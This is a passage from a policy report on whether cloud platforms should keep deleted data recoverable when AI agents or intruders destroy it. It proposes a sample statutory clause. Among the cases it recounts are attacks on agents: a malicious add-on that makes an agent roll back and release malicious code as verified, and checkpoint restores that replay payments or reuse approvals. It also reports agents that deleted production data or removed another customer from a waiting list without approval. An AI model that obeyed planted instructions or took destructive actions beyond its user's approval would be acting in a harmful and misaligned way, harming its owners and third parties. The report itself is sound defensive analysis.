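The best evidence on how much recoverable copies help comes from *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 481 attacks on organisations between 2019 and 2023, using records from the Dutch police and a firm that helps victims respond. Victims paid in 119 cases (24.7%). Those with fully recoverable backups were much less likely to negotiate or pay. *Ransomware* (University of Twente, 2025), which summarises Meurs's doctoral research, reports that they were 27 times less likely to pay.

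These are associations, and organisations with good backups probably differ in other ways. Still, the result is plausible, because a victim who can restore the data has less reason to pay. Paying does not guarantee recovery. Three of the 119 never received a key, and eight received one that at first worked badly or only in part. In a 2020 case, attackers deleted a manufacturer's backups and, once paid, initially handed over only one of three keys.

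A backup can't undo theft. Storm-0501 copied its victim's data before deleting anything, so it could still have threatened to publish the data after a complete restore. Meurs and colleagues found that attackers were more likely to open negotiations if they had stolen data, but the theft had no significant effect on whether victims paid.

Vendor surveys give larger and less reliable numbers. Sophos' *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes* reports a median ransom demand of $2.3 million when attackers had compromised the backups and $1 million when they had not. Sophos sells security products. It also acknowledges that victims with compromised backups may have had weaker defences overall, so the gap doesn't measure how much the backups mattered.

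### What each defence stops, and which mistakes it makes permanent

Every protection against an intruder also restricts the legitimate owner. For example, if nobody can delete a copy quickly, the owner can't quickly delete one that should never have existed.

The most direct defence is to keep purge rights away from the accounts that do everyday work, so that a stolen token or a hijacked agent can't be used to purge data. The NCSC recommends that no customer account, whether it belongs to an administrator or a program, be able to delete data from the area where soft-deleted backups are held. The customer and the provider would agree in advance on a separate channel for exceptional requests, such as a phone call with a passphrase.

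A customer can also give purge rights to a second account of its own. This protects less, because an administrator may be able to grant itself the same rights, much as Storm-0501 made itself an owner. Either way, a mistaken upload takes longer to remove. If an agent saves medical records to the wrong backup, they stay there until the window ends or someone completes the exceptional procedure.

The owner also needs a way to reach the backups that an intruder can't block, because an attacker who disables every account with access to them doesn't need to delete them. The NCSC therefore advises against rules that limit access to a single account, and wants customers to be able to reach the backup service even when all their own systems are down.

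Delaying changes to retention settings stops an intruder from setting the window to zero and then deleting everything. Suppose the window lasts *W* days and a request to cut it to zero takes effect after *d* days. The intruder can delete the data now and wait *W* days for the purge, or request the cut, wait *d* days and then delete. From the first hostile request, the victim therefore has

min(*W*, *d*)

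days to react. With a 30-day window and a one-day delay, that is one day. The delay should be at least as long as the window, and the platform has to send an alert that an intruder can't suppress, because while the change is pending no data is missing. The cost falls on customers who lengthen the window by mistake. If someone types 90 days instead of 9, the correction is itself a reduction and has to wait.

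Requiring a second approver stops an attacker with a single stolen account from carrying out a destructive action alone. After an attack on the medical technology company Stryker on 11 March 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to tighten the systems they use to manage employees' devices. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, CISA wants a second administrator to approve actions such as wiping devices, running scripts and changing administrators' roles. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports similar advice from Microsoft. Role changes need approval because an intruder who can appoint administrators could otherwise appoint the approver.

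An approved purge is final, and approvers sometimes miss problems, as Atlassian's reviewers did. A company with only one administrator has no second person to approve a purge, and a second agent that reads the same planted text as the first may well approve it.

Copies in a separate account protect against someone who controls only the main one, but much less if one login opens both accounts or an intruder can move from one to the other. Storm-0501 failed to sign in as an administrator in one of its victim's cloud environments and succeeded in another. Ordinary replication repeats deletions, so the copying must work differently. But a copy that ignores deletions also keeps data that was deleted for good reason. If an agent removes a leaked customer list from the main account, the list stays in the other one, where the staff who notice the leak may have no access.

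A retention lock gives the strongest protection, because it stops even administrators from deleting a copy before a set date. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets*, a government alert on attacks like Codefinger's, refers customers to Object Lock, S3's retention lock. The Azure case suggests that customers should check whether a lock restricts their administrators, since some of the policies in that case did not. Customers also need to protect their encryption keys, because a locked copy is useless without its key.

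By design, nobody can correct a mistake in a lock. If an agent locks 100,000 GB for seven years instead of seven days, storage at $0.023 per GB-month costs about $193,000 instead of $530. Locked copies also delay the erasure of personal data. A platform could limit the damage by capping the length of locks and treating each new lock as provisional for a day. An intruder could then remove locks less than a day old, but not older ones.

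### Reading what somebody meant to delete

Retained data is useful to a thief if the owner believes it is gone. Developers sometimes accidentally publish a password or token when they save a version of their code to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. Many then rewrite the project's history so that the version no longer appears. GitHub still keeps that version, and anyone who knows its identifier can open it.

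In *How I Scanned all of GitHub's "Oops Commits" for Leaked Secrets* (2025), the security researcher Sharon Brizinov described a search of the public versions that developers had removed in this way since 2020. The search found thousands of secrets that still worked. One was a token that gave administrator rights over all the repositories of Istio, a widely used program that manages traffic between the parts of large applications. An attacker could have used it to add code to software that many companies run, or to delete the project. Istio's team revoked the token soon after Brizinov reported it.

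As far as Brizinov could tell, GitHub keeps such versions forever. TechSpot's *Sensitive data published through GitHub can be accessed even after being deleted* reports that GitHub, responding to earlier research, said this access is intended and documented. A reversal window can avoid the same exposure if the platform blocks reading while an item is in the deleted state, as Google's object storage does, and purges the item on time.

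Permission to restore an item can amount to permission to read it. A hijacked agent that can restore files could bring back a deleted list of passwords and send it to an attacker. The platform can reduce this risk by restoring an item with its former access rules, so that whoever restores it gains no new right to open it. But those rules should be updated to exclude anyone who has lost access since the deletion, such as a dismissed employee.

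Deletion is the wrong remedy for leaked passwords and tokens, because a deleted token still works until somebody revokes it. Truffle Security's *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported* reports that 74% of 10,000 secrets leaked on GitHub were still valid a month later. In more than half the cases where developers removed the exposed file, they never replaced the key. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* finds the same habit on GitLab and Bitbucket. The company sells a scanner for leaked secrets. It also published Brizinov's research, so these sources are not independent. Revoking a token makes the retained copy harmless, but a leaked salary list can't be revoked, so the length of the window matters more for that kind of data.

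### Restoring harmful files and storing junk

An attacker may also want a victim to restore something the victim was right to delete. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, demonstrated this with Hermes, an agent that saves a checkpoint of a project's files before editing them. They gave the agent an add-on whose instructions an attacker had written. The agent removed malicious code from a project, and a trusted scanner passed the cleaned files. The add-on then caused an error, which led the user to roll back to the checkpoint. The rollback restored the malicious code, but the agent still had the clean scan result and released the project as verified.

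The scan and checkpoint were both authentic, but the scan result belonged to a different version of the files. Platforms and agents can prevent this by tying each scan or approval to the exact version it covers and by treating restored files as unchecked.

An attacker can use a reversal window to run up the owner's storage bill. If a hijacked agent writes 50,000 GB of junk to its owner's account and deletes it the same day, at $0.023 per GB-month a seven-day window adds about $265 to the bill and a 30-day window about $1,130. If the agent can lock the junk against deletion for ten years, the cost rises to $138,000, so permission to set a lock can be more dangerous than permission to delete.

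An attacker can also create junk that pushes out good copies, as mass deletion can in Grafana's recycle bin. Hermes has this weakness too, because by default it keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. To avoid this, the NCSC recommends keeping backups for a fixed time instead of keeping a fixed number, but that doesn't limit the storage bill. A platform could cap storage and, when the customer reaches the cap, refuse new data from the credential being used instead of purging old copies. The attacker could then interrupt the customer's work but wouldn't destroy anything.

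Reserved names allow a smaller abuse. Microsoft reserves the name of a deleted key vault, so an intruder who deletes one prevents its owner from creating a replacement with the same name. The owner can restore the old vault instead, unless the intruder has also removed their permission to do so. Releasing names immediately could be worse, because where all customers share one set of names, a stranger could register the freed name and receive whatever the owner's programs still send there.

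### Restored agents that act twice

Rolling back an agent creates a further risk, because the agent loses its memory of what it did after the checkpoint while the effects of those actions outside the agent remain. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that exploit this.

In one example of action replay, a user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank completes the transfer. The agent then requests a receipt from a service that Bob controls, and the service returns a reply that crashes the agent. The software restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, and the agent sends the payment request again. Banks and other services usually catch repeated requests by their reference number. A conventional program can be made to reuse the number on a retry, but a language model writes the request again from scratch and may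 choose a different one. If it does, the bank processes the retry as a new payment, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

The other attack reuses an approval that should work only once. A manager approves the deletion of Alice's data after a valid erasure request, and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then restores the agent to its state just after the approval and tells it to delete Bob's data. The agent still holds the approval and has no record of using it. If the server checks only that the approval is genuine, and not whether it has already been used, it deletes Bob's data too.

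Zheng and colleagues tested both attacks on Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank, cloud provider and approval service. All ten restores produced a duplicate action, compared with none in ten runs without a restore. Reusing an approval worked in both attempts when the server kept no record of used approvals, and failed whenever it kept one. The samples are tiny, but the approval result follows from the design, since a server without a record cannot recognise a second use. They also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that guarantees an outside action will run exactly once.

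ACRFence, a proposed defence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded answer instead of running the call again. If the recipient or another important detail has changed, it blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. If the call would reuse a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent beforehand.

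Zheng and colleagues did not build this system, so their results show that the attacks work but not how well the defence would work. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or that an attacker could fool it. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) tests how five frameworks behave when they resume from a checkpoint, then presents a working repair of the same general type.

Changing when the checkpoint is saved doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the checkpoint. With the action first, 90 of the 96 went wrong on recovery, typically by repeating the action. Saving the checkpoint first led to 93 failures, because the agent resumed as if it had already acted. They conclude that the outside service has to help, for instance by recognising a repeated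 request or by keeping a lasting record of what it has done. Ordinary software could also create the reference number and save it before the payment, so that the model can't invent a new one.

Databases have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues cite a reported fault in Vault, HashiCorp's store for secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after somebody restored a snapshot. If a platform keeps its list of spent approvals in the database that a customer rolls back, the restore makes those approvals valid again. The platform should store that list outside the database, like the list of erasures that staff replay after a restore.

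### Designs against three threats

The table assumes that each design also covers overwritten data, and that the mistaken agent and the hijacked agent have the same ordinary rights.

| Design | Mistaken agent | Hijacked agent with ordinary rights | Intruder with administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window that ordinary credentials can shorten or bypass | Works unless the agent changes the setting or purges | Fails | Fails |
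| Fixed window that no customer account can shorten or bypass | Works if somebody notices in time | Works if somebody notices in time | Buys time, but the intruder may silence alerts and wait |
| Purge rights held by a different customer account | Works until the window ends | Works until the window ends | Fails if the intruder can take over that account or grant itself the right |
| Delayed cuts to the window, with an alert | Works if the delay is as long as the window | Works if somebody acts on the alert | Works only if the alert reaches somebody outside the intruder's control |
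| Second approver for purges | Works if the approver spots the error | Works unless the request looks routine | Fails if the intruder controls or can appoint the approver |
| Copy in a separate account that ignores deletions | Restores the last good copy | Restores the last good copy | Works if the intruder cannot reach the other account |
| Retention lock on copies, with protected keys | Restores the last locked copy | Restores the last locked copy, but the agent must not be able to lock junk | Restores the last locked copy, if somebody notices before the lock expires |

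## What a requirement could look like, and the case for and against one

Some platforms protect deleted data even though no law requires it. AWS makes every customer wait at least seven days before it deletes an encryption key. Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour hold to deletions made through its API. A legal requirement is worth having only if platforms would otherwise leave gaps that customers can't see or avoid, and if it could close those gaps at a reasonable cost.

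### Why a duty might be needed

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose "rollback infrastructure", which would include tools to void or undo an agent's actions and a way for people to request this. They expect resistance from the businesses that would have to undo the actions. For example, an online shop can't easily predict demand if customers' agents reverse orders at widely varying rates. They argue that governments could intervene if the benefits outweigh such drawbacks, just as US federal law already lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

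Under that law, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a card. The precedent only partly fits deletion. An agent usually acts with a credential that its owner gave it or left accessible, so a bank or platform could argue that the owner authorised the action. The card rules also shift a loss from one party to another, since a shop that has already shipped the goods may lose the payment. Restoring a deleted disk causes no one a loss beyond the storage space the platform used to keep it, so a cloud host has less reason to object than a shop does.

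A better argument for a duty is that customers rarely notice a missing safeguard before they need it. They can easily compare two hosts' prices, but to find out whether each host can undo a deletion, they would have to delete something through the dashboard, the API and the command line, then try to get it back each time. They can't rely on the documentation instead, as Railway's conflicting statements about its command line showed. A platform gains few customers from a protection they can't see, so competition alone will probably supply too little of it.

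Customers also can't fix a gap in a platform's interface. Abdelwahab calls it a "bitter irony" that Railway had already built many protections and the agent bypassed them by using the legacy endpoint. The effective window depends on the fastest route to a purge, so an agent that finds one unprotected interface can avoid the protections on nine others. An agent may try any route its token permits, while people tend to stay in the dashboard they know.

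Some of the harm falls on people who chose neither the agent nor the platform, such as the drivers who came to collect cars from PocketOS's customers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't reverse it. A platform and its customer have too little reason to pay for protection when someone else bears part of the loss.

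A point in Chan and colleagues' paper weakens the case for a requirement. A rollback tool is useful even if hardly anyone else has one, unlike a shared communication protocol, which two agents can use only if both sides adopt it. Careful customers can therefore move to a platform with a good reversal window today, if they can tell which platforms have one.

### The case against

Many engineers would spend the money on prevention first. Railway offers staged changes, which users can review before they take effect, and separate environments for testing and production. Its newer connection for agents uses short-lived tokens, limited to the projects a customer selects. If these measures stop a deletion, there is no outage, nothing to restore and no personal data lingering in storage. Abdelwahab recommends all of them, but he also wants destructive actions to be reversible.

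Prevention should probably come first in any budget, but it fails in ways that a reversal window doesn't. Crane, for example, had a token with far more power than he knew, so he had no reason to replace it. The effects of the two defences also multiply. If narrower tokens halve the number of serious mistakes and a reversal window lets the customer undo 97% of the rest, 1.5% of the original losses remain.

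A second objection is that easy undo makes people careless. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the consequences of a mistake. Chan and colleagues warn that developers might put less work into oversight tools and users might watch their agents less closely. They suggest treating rollback like insurance, with a premium, a deductible or a share of each loss that the user pays.

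How much this matters depends on whether the carelessness spreads to actions that nobody can undo. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance each year of a mistaken deletion, which costs $200,000 if the data is gone and $5,000 if the firm can restore it. The firm discovers one in 20 of these mistakes too late to restore the data. It also has a 10% chance each year of a mistaken payment that costs $50,000 and that no reversal window covers. The table gives its expected yearly losses.

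| | No window | Window, same care | Window, three times as many mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletions | $20,000 | $1,475 | $4,425 |
| Mistaken payments | $5,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | $25,000 | $6,475 | $19,425 |

If the firm makes three times as many mistakes of both kinds, it loses most of the benefit of the window, and if it makes four times as many, it is worse off than it was without one. Carelessness about deletions alone would do far less damage, because almost all deletions could still be reversed. These inputs are invented, and Chan and colleagues have no measurements of the effect either.

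Customers already bear part of the loss from a deletion, something like an insurance deductible, because the service goes down at once and they lose business until the restore finishes. Charging for restores as well could make a customer hesitate while the recovery window is running, so it would be better to charge only those who restore unusually often.

Small platforms also object that the engineering would cost them more per customer. Storage costs depend on the amount of data, but the engineering work is much the same for any host. If a platform spends $300,000 on building and testing a reversal window, that comes to $300 for each of 1,000 customers, or 30 cents for each of a million. A host that rents its storage from a larger cloud may be able to use that company's soft deletion and save much of the work. Giving small hosts longer to comply would be better than exempting them, because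 an exemption would leave their customers unprotected, and those customers are often small firms with no backups of their own.

Finally, a rule may write the wrong design into law. A legislator who had required daily backups a few years ago would have missed database branches, which now restore large databases in seconds. Engineers also still disagree about which part of the system should handle the undo. miclchen's blog post *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?* proposes a layer of software between an agent and every service it uses. The layer would turn emails into drafts and deletions into moves to the trash, and a person would approve the results in batches.

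miclchen is frank about the costs. By the post's own rough estimate, a person needs two to five minutes to review 20 routine actions. Urgent messages have to wait, and engineers have to write an adapter for each service. An agent that believes it has sent an email may also write a follow-up to a message nobody has received. Another weakness matters more for a case like PocketOS, because an agent that finds a stray token can call the platform directly and bypass the layer. A law that prescribed this design would leave that route open.

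Anthropic considers it too early to mandate specific patterns of interaction between people and agents. It warns that such rules, for example a requirement that humans approve every action, could "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It did not discuss how long a platform should keep deleted data, so opponents of a reversal window can't fairly cite it as support. They can still make a similar argument that the evidence is thin, since nobody has published how long customers take to notice what an agent has deleted.

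### Approving beforehand or reversing afterwards

The main alternative to a reversal window is to make the agent ask for approval before acting. Claude Code asks by default, but Anthropic's data shows that people turn on full automatic approval more often as they get used to the tool. Users with fewer than 50 sessions do so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is above 40%.

Growing trust is only one possible reason. Some users may have disliked the default from the start and only later changed it, and anyone who reaches 750 sessions is a heavy user who probably differs from the average beginner. Whatever the cause, the most experienced users run two out of five sessions without an approval step.

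When Claude Code asks for permission, users agree 93% of the time, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which also describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. The 93% doesn't prove inattention, because if only one request in 100 is a mistake, somebody who accepts 93 is refusing more than necessary. But in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues worried that approvals could become a "rubber stamp". IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, advises organisations in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to track how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they answer, because few refusals or very fast answers may mean that nobody is really checking.

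We can roughly compare approvals with a window if we assume that mistaken deletions are equally likely in every session, that new users run 20% of their sessions without approvals and experienced users 40%, and that people catch half the mistakes they are asked to approve. We also assume that the window lasts seven days and works as in the earlier cost model, where people take an average of either two or ten days to notice a loss.

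| Safeguard | Data lost for good, new user | Data lost for good, experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals only | 60% of mistakes | 70% |
| Window only, noticed after 2 days on average | 3% | 3% |
| Window only, noticed after 10 days on average | 50% | 50% |
| Both, noticed after 2 days on average | 2% | 2% |
| Both, noticed after 10 days on average | 30% | 35% |

The window's advantage shrinks the longer people take to notice a loss. The share of mistakes people actually catch when asked for approval is unknown. If it were 90%, approvals alone would leave a new user with 28% of the losses and an experienced user with 46%, which is better than a window if the loss takes ten days to notice. The table also counts only lost data, while an approval that works prevents the outage as well.

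An approval step keeps the data safe if nobody responds, but it fails when a person approves the deletion without thinking. A reversal window fails when nobody acts before it closes, because the data is then purged. The window seems the better choice for a production database, since people will usually complain if the database disappears. For an old archive that nobody opens, the approval step may be the only time a person considers the deletion.

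Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. It interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Interrupting can rescue a long task that has gone wrong, but it does little to stop a single request that takes effect immediately. A reversal window extends the time for stepping in from seconds to days. It therefore fits the test Anthropic prefers for oversight rules, whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, although Anthropic did not apply that test to platforms.

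Shavit and colleagues say that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions they approve in advance. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, organised its own IT support this way. Dayos's agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer because the company considers them minor and fully reversible. An engineer must approve another 30%, and the agent may not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The example shows that this arrangement is practical, but Dayos reports only lower software costs and no error rates, so it doesn't establish that the arrangement is safe.

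Even if deletions were reversible, a business would still need to approve emails and payments to outsiders before they are sent. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, which suggests that people could focus on a small number of requests. But when Waghmare and Sufi replayed old runs, the agent had to ask for approval almost as often as before.

### Duties that already exist

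Several laws already make companies keep, restore or return data. Article 25 of the EU Data Act requires cloud service contracts to give a departing customer at least 30 days after the agreed switching period to retrieve its data. The provider must then erase it. Legislators can therefore impose a minimum holding period on a whole industry and combine it with a duty to delete. But this period starts only when the contract ends, so the Act gives a customer no right to recover a database that an agent deletes mid-contract.

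EU rules for the financial sector are more detailed. Article 12 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have backup policies, test their backups and restores periodically, and set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function. A firm that restores data on its own systems must use systems separate from the source. The financial firm is responsible for meeting these requirements, though it usually passes some of them on to its cloud host by contract. Because the firm sets its own objectives, a bank with recent enough backups could comply without having any period in which a deletion can be undone.

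In the United States, the security rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires organisations to maintain "retrievable exact copies" of electronic health information and to have procedures for restoring lost data. Unusually for a backup duty, it applies directly to platforms, because it covers companies that handle such information for a hospital or insurer, including cloud hosts. But it doesn't give customers a way to restore data themselves or a set period in which to do so.

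| Existing rule | Who must act | What starts the duty | What an agent's deletion would leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act, Article 25 | Cloud provider | The end of the contract | Anything deleted before then |
| DORA, Article 12 | Financial firm | Applies at all times | Work since the last backup, within the firm's own targets |
| HIPAA security rule | Health organisation and its service providers | Applies at all times | Work since the last exact copy |
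| GDPR, Article 32 | Whoever controls or processes personal data | Applies at all times | Data about anything other than people |

Enacted AI laws mostly regulate AI systems and their developers, not the services that agents act on. The nearest provision is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, but ordinarily not coding assistants. Reversing an output also differs from restoring data on another company's servers. California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require cloud hosts to keep data their customers delete.

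Government guidance on agents published in 2026 mentions reversibility. On 1 May, CISA (2026) and five other security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published advice on adopting agents. The version published by the Australian Signals Directorate recommends building in the ability to reverse actions after a task has run, and classifying an agent's actions partly by how reversible they are. It also recommends that a human approve the deletion of critical records, and advises organisations to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. IMDA likewise treats reversibility as one factor in an agent's risk and suggests human approval before permanent deletion.

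This is advice to organisations that build, sell or use agents. A database host whose customers bring their own agents may not think it is any of these. A customer could follow every recommendation and still depend on a host with an unprotected endpoint. The guidance is useful mainly because a court, insurer or buyer could later treat it as describing ordinary good practice.

In the United States, the standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. It opened its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) in January and, according to the software vendor Aguardic, asked specifically about rolling back unwanted actions. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues have since summarized the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups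 of agents. The catalogue already covers backup and recovery, so a reversal window would be a modest addition.

### Choosing an instrument

Governments are large customers, so one that wants longer recovery windows could start by refusing to buy storage without them, rather than by passing a law. To sell to US federal agencies, cloud companies already have to meet controls from NIST's catalogue. Once a provider has built the protection for government customers, offering it to everyone else costs less. But procurement does little about hosts that never sell to governments, which may include small hosts popular with app builders.

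A technical standard could supply the missing information about reversibility. MCP's labels can mark a deletion as destructive but can't specify how long it can be reversed. If they also included that period and the command to restore the item, an agent or its supervising software could treat a deletion that is reversible for 14 days differently from one that is immediately permanent. This work could plausibly happen under NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which favours industry-led standards and open protocols. However, labelling a safeguard doesn't create it, and the label reaches only agents that use the labelled tool, which the PocketOS agent did not.

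Insurers could charge less, or agree to cover data loss, if a customer's platforms have reversal windows that have been tested. They would have a reason to check that restores work, which many customers don't do. To set a fair discount, they would need to know how often agents delete data and how often customers recover it, and those figures don't yet exist. This approach also wouldn't reach customers who don't buy insurance.

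Liability would let platforms choose their own precautions and make them pay when those turn out to be inadequate. But it is hard to decide who should have prevented a loss. In a hypothetical example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys a plane ticket to Japan instead. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company running it could have required approval, the user could have withheld the power to buy, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. A court considering the PocketOS incident would have a similar list of parties to weigh, with Railway in place of the airline.

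The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would create only a weak incentive for reversal windows, because the developer would pay but the platform decides whether to keep deleted data. A developer might train its agents to avoid deletions, or it might steer them towards platforms with long windows, which would put some pressure on hosts. A customer who runs the agent, as Crane did, also might not count as a third party. The rental firms' drivers are more likely to count, though each lost much less.

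| Instrument | What it does well | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Covers every host, and in the EU can justify a short delay in erasing personal data | Slow to pass and to correct |
| Procurement condition | Quick to introduce and easy to revise | Misses hosts with no government customers |
| Technical standard | Makes windows visible to customers and agents | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it |
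| Insurance term | Rewards restores that somebody has tested | Lacks data and covers only the insured |
| Liability for platforms | Leaves the method to the platform | Blame is hard to divide, and contracts often cap damages |
| Liability for AI developers | Encourages safer agents | Reaches the platform only indirectly |

It would make sense to start with disclosure and procurement, which are cheap and would produce the missing figures, and to reserve a statute for whole resources such as disks, databases and projects. Losing one of these can ruin a business, and keeping it a little longer is cheap. At the AWS disk price used earlier, a full 1,000 GB disk costs $70 a month, so holding it for another 14 days costs a little over $32. The case for compelling platforms to keep every overwritten file is weaker because those storage costs can grow uncontrollably.

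### A sample clause

The following draft could be a section of a statute or, with small changes, a term in a public contract. It sets a fixed minimum for whole resources and an adjustable default for the data inside them.

1. *Scope.* This duty applies to any provider that stores data or runs computing resources for customers and lets them delete, overwrite or replace either. It covers requests through every interface, whether a person, a script or an agent sends them, and includes requests from the provider's own staff and software.
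2. *Minimum window.* After a request removes or replaces a whole disk, database, project or account, the provider must be able to restore it for 14 days to its state just before the request, with its contents, backups, identifiers and permissions. For data that a request deletes or overwrites inside a resource, the default window is 7 days. A customer may shorten this default, but the change takes effect after 7 days and does not apply to data already deleted or overwritten.
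3. *Erasure requests.* Paragraph 2 does not apply when a customer erases one person's records at that person's request. The provider must offer a separate command for this, which ordinary credentials cannot use, which a person must release and which has a daily limit.
4. *Temporary data.* A customer may mark a resource as temporary when creating it, and paragraph 2 then does not apply to it. Nobody may add the mark later.
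5. *Purge rights.* No customer credential may purge an item to which paragraph 2 applies before its window ends. A customer may request an earlier purge only through a separate channel agreed in advance. Until the purge, the provider must block access to the item and may use it only to restore it.
6. *Restoring.* A customer must be able to restore an item without help from the provider's staff. If the original is still in use, the provider must restore to a separate copy. A restore cancels the purge.
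7. *Tests.* At least every three months, the provider must delete and restore test resources of each type through each interface. It must publish how long the restores took and what failed to come back.
8. *Disclosure.* The reply to every destructive request must state whether the customer can undo it, until when and how. Each year, the provider must publish how many deletions customers reversed and how many days after the request they did so.
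9. *Small providers.* A provider below a set size has two extra years to comply with paragraphs 2 to 7.
10. *Review.* The regulator must review both windows every two years, using the figures published under paragraph 8.

The 14-day period is a judgement, and it is shorter than the roughly 30 days that the cost model gave for a firm that doesn't know how quickly it notices mistakes. It covers a ten-day office closure with time left for a restore, and a provider can offer longer. The default is shorter for data inside a resource because that data turns over faster and because erasure requests must be answered within one month.

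| Part of the clause | Objection or problem it answers |
|---|---|
| Scope | One unprotected interface defeats the rest |
| Minimum window | An agent or intruder can switch protection off; rules may fix the wrong design, since the text leaves the method open |
| Erasure requests | Keeping personal data breaks the duty to erase it |
| Temporary data | Storage costs too much for short-lived data |
| Purge rights | Attackers can purge held data or read it |
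| Restoring | The data survives, but the customer waits days for staff; a restore erases later work |
| Tests | Backups exist but don't restore |
| Disclosure | Customers can't see a missing safeguard; nobody knows how quickly they notice mistakes |
| Small providers | Small platforms bear a disproportionate cost |
| Review | It is too early to know the right length |

A platform could comply with every paragraph of the requirement and still issue tokens with far too much power, so the requirement doesn't address the argument that prevention should come first. A legislator convinced by that argument could add a duty to offer tokens limited to particular operations, as Crane wanted. Moral hazard also remains, because customers may be less careful when they can reverse a mistake, although they still bear the outage and pay for the storage.

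Paragraph 5 will annoy some legitimate customers because it stops them from quickly removing a file they uploaded by mistake. Blocking access during the window reduces the danger, but the provider still holds the file.

### The clause applied to earlier cases

| Case | Effect of the clause |
|---|---|
| PocketOS's production volume | Crane could have restored it himself on Friday, before the drivers arrived |
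| Railway project with merchants' records, deleted from the command line | The owner would have had 14 days to restore it |
| Tables dropped inside a Railway database | The customer would have had 7 days, unless they had shortened the default earlier |
| Atlassian's 883 deleted sites | The sites would have kept their identifiers, and the permanent-delete mode could not have removed whole sites |
| 48,218 files on a developer's own machine | None, because no platform was involved |
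| Shop's email to the wrong customer | None |

Atlassian's case shows why the requirement has to cover actions by a provider's own staff. Its customers had not requested the deletion, so a rule limited to customers' requests would not have covered the largest loss in the table.

The Australian waiting list is harder to classify. If the business kept its list in a hosted database, paragraph 2 would require the removed entry to be kept for seven days, and staff could put the customer's name back. By then the agent's user might have taken the free place, and the business would have to decide which of them should have it.
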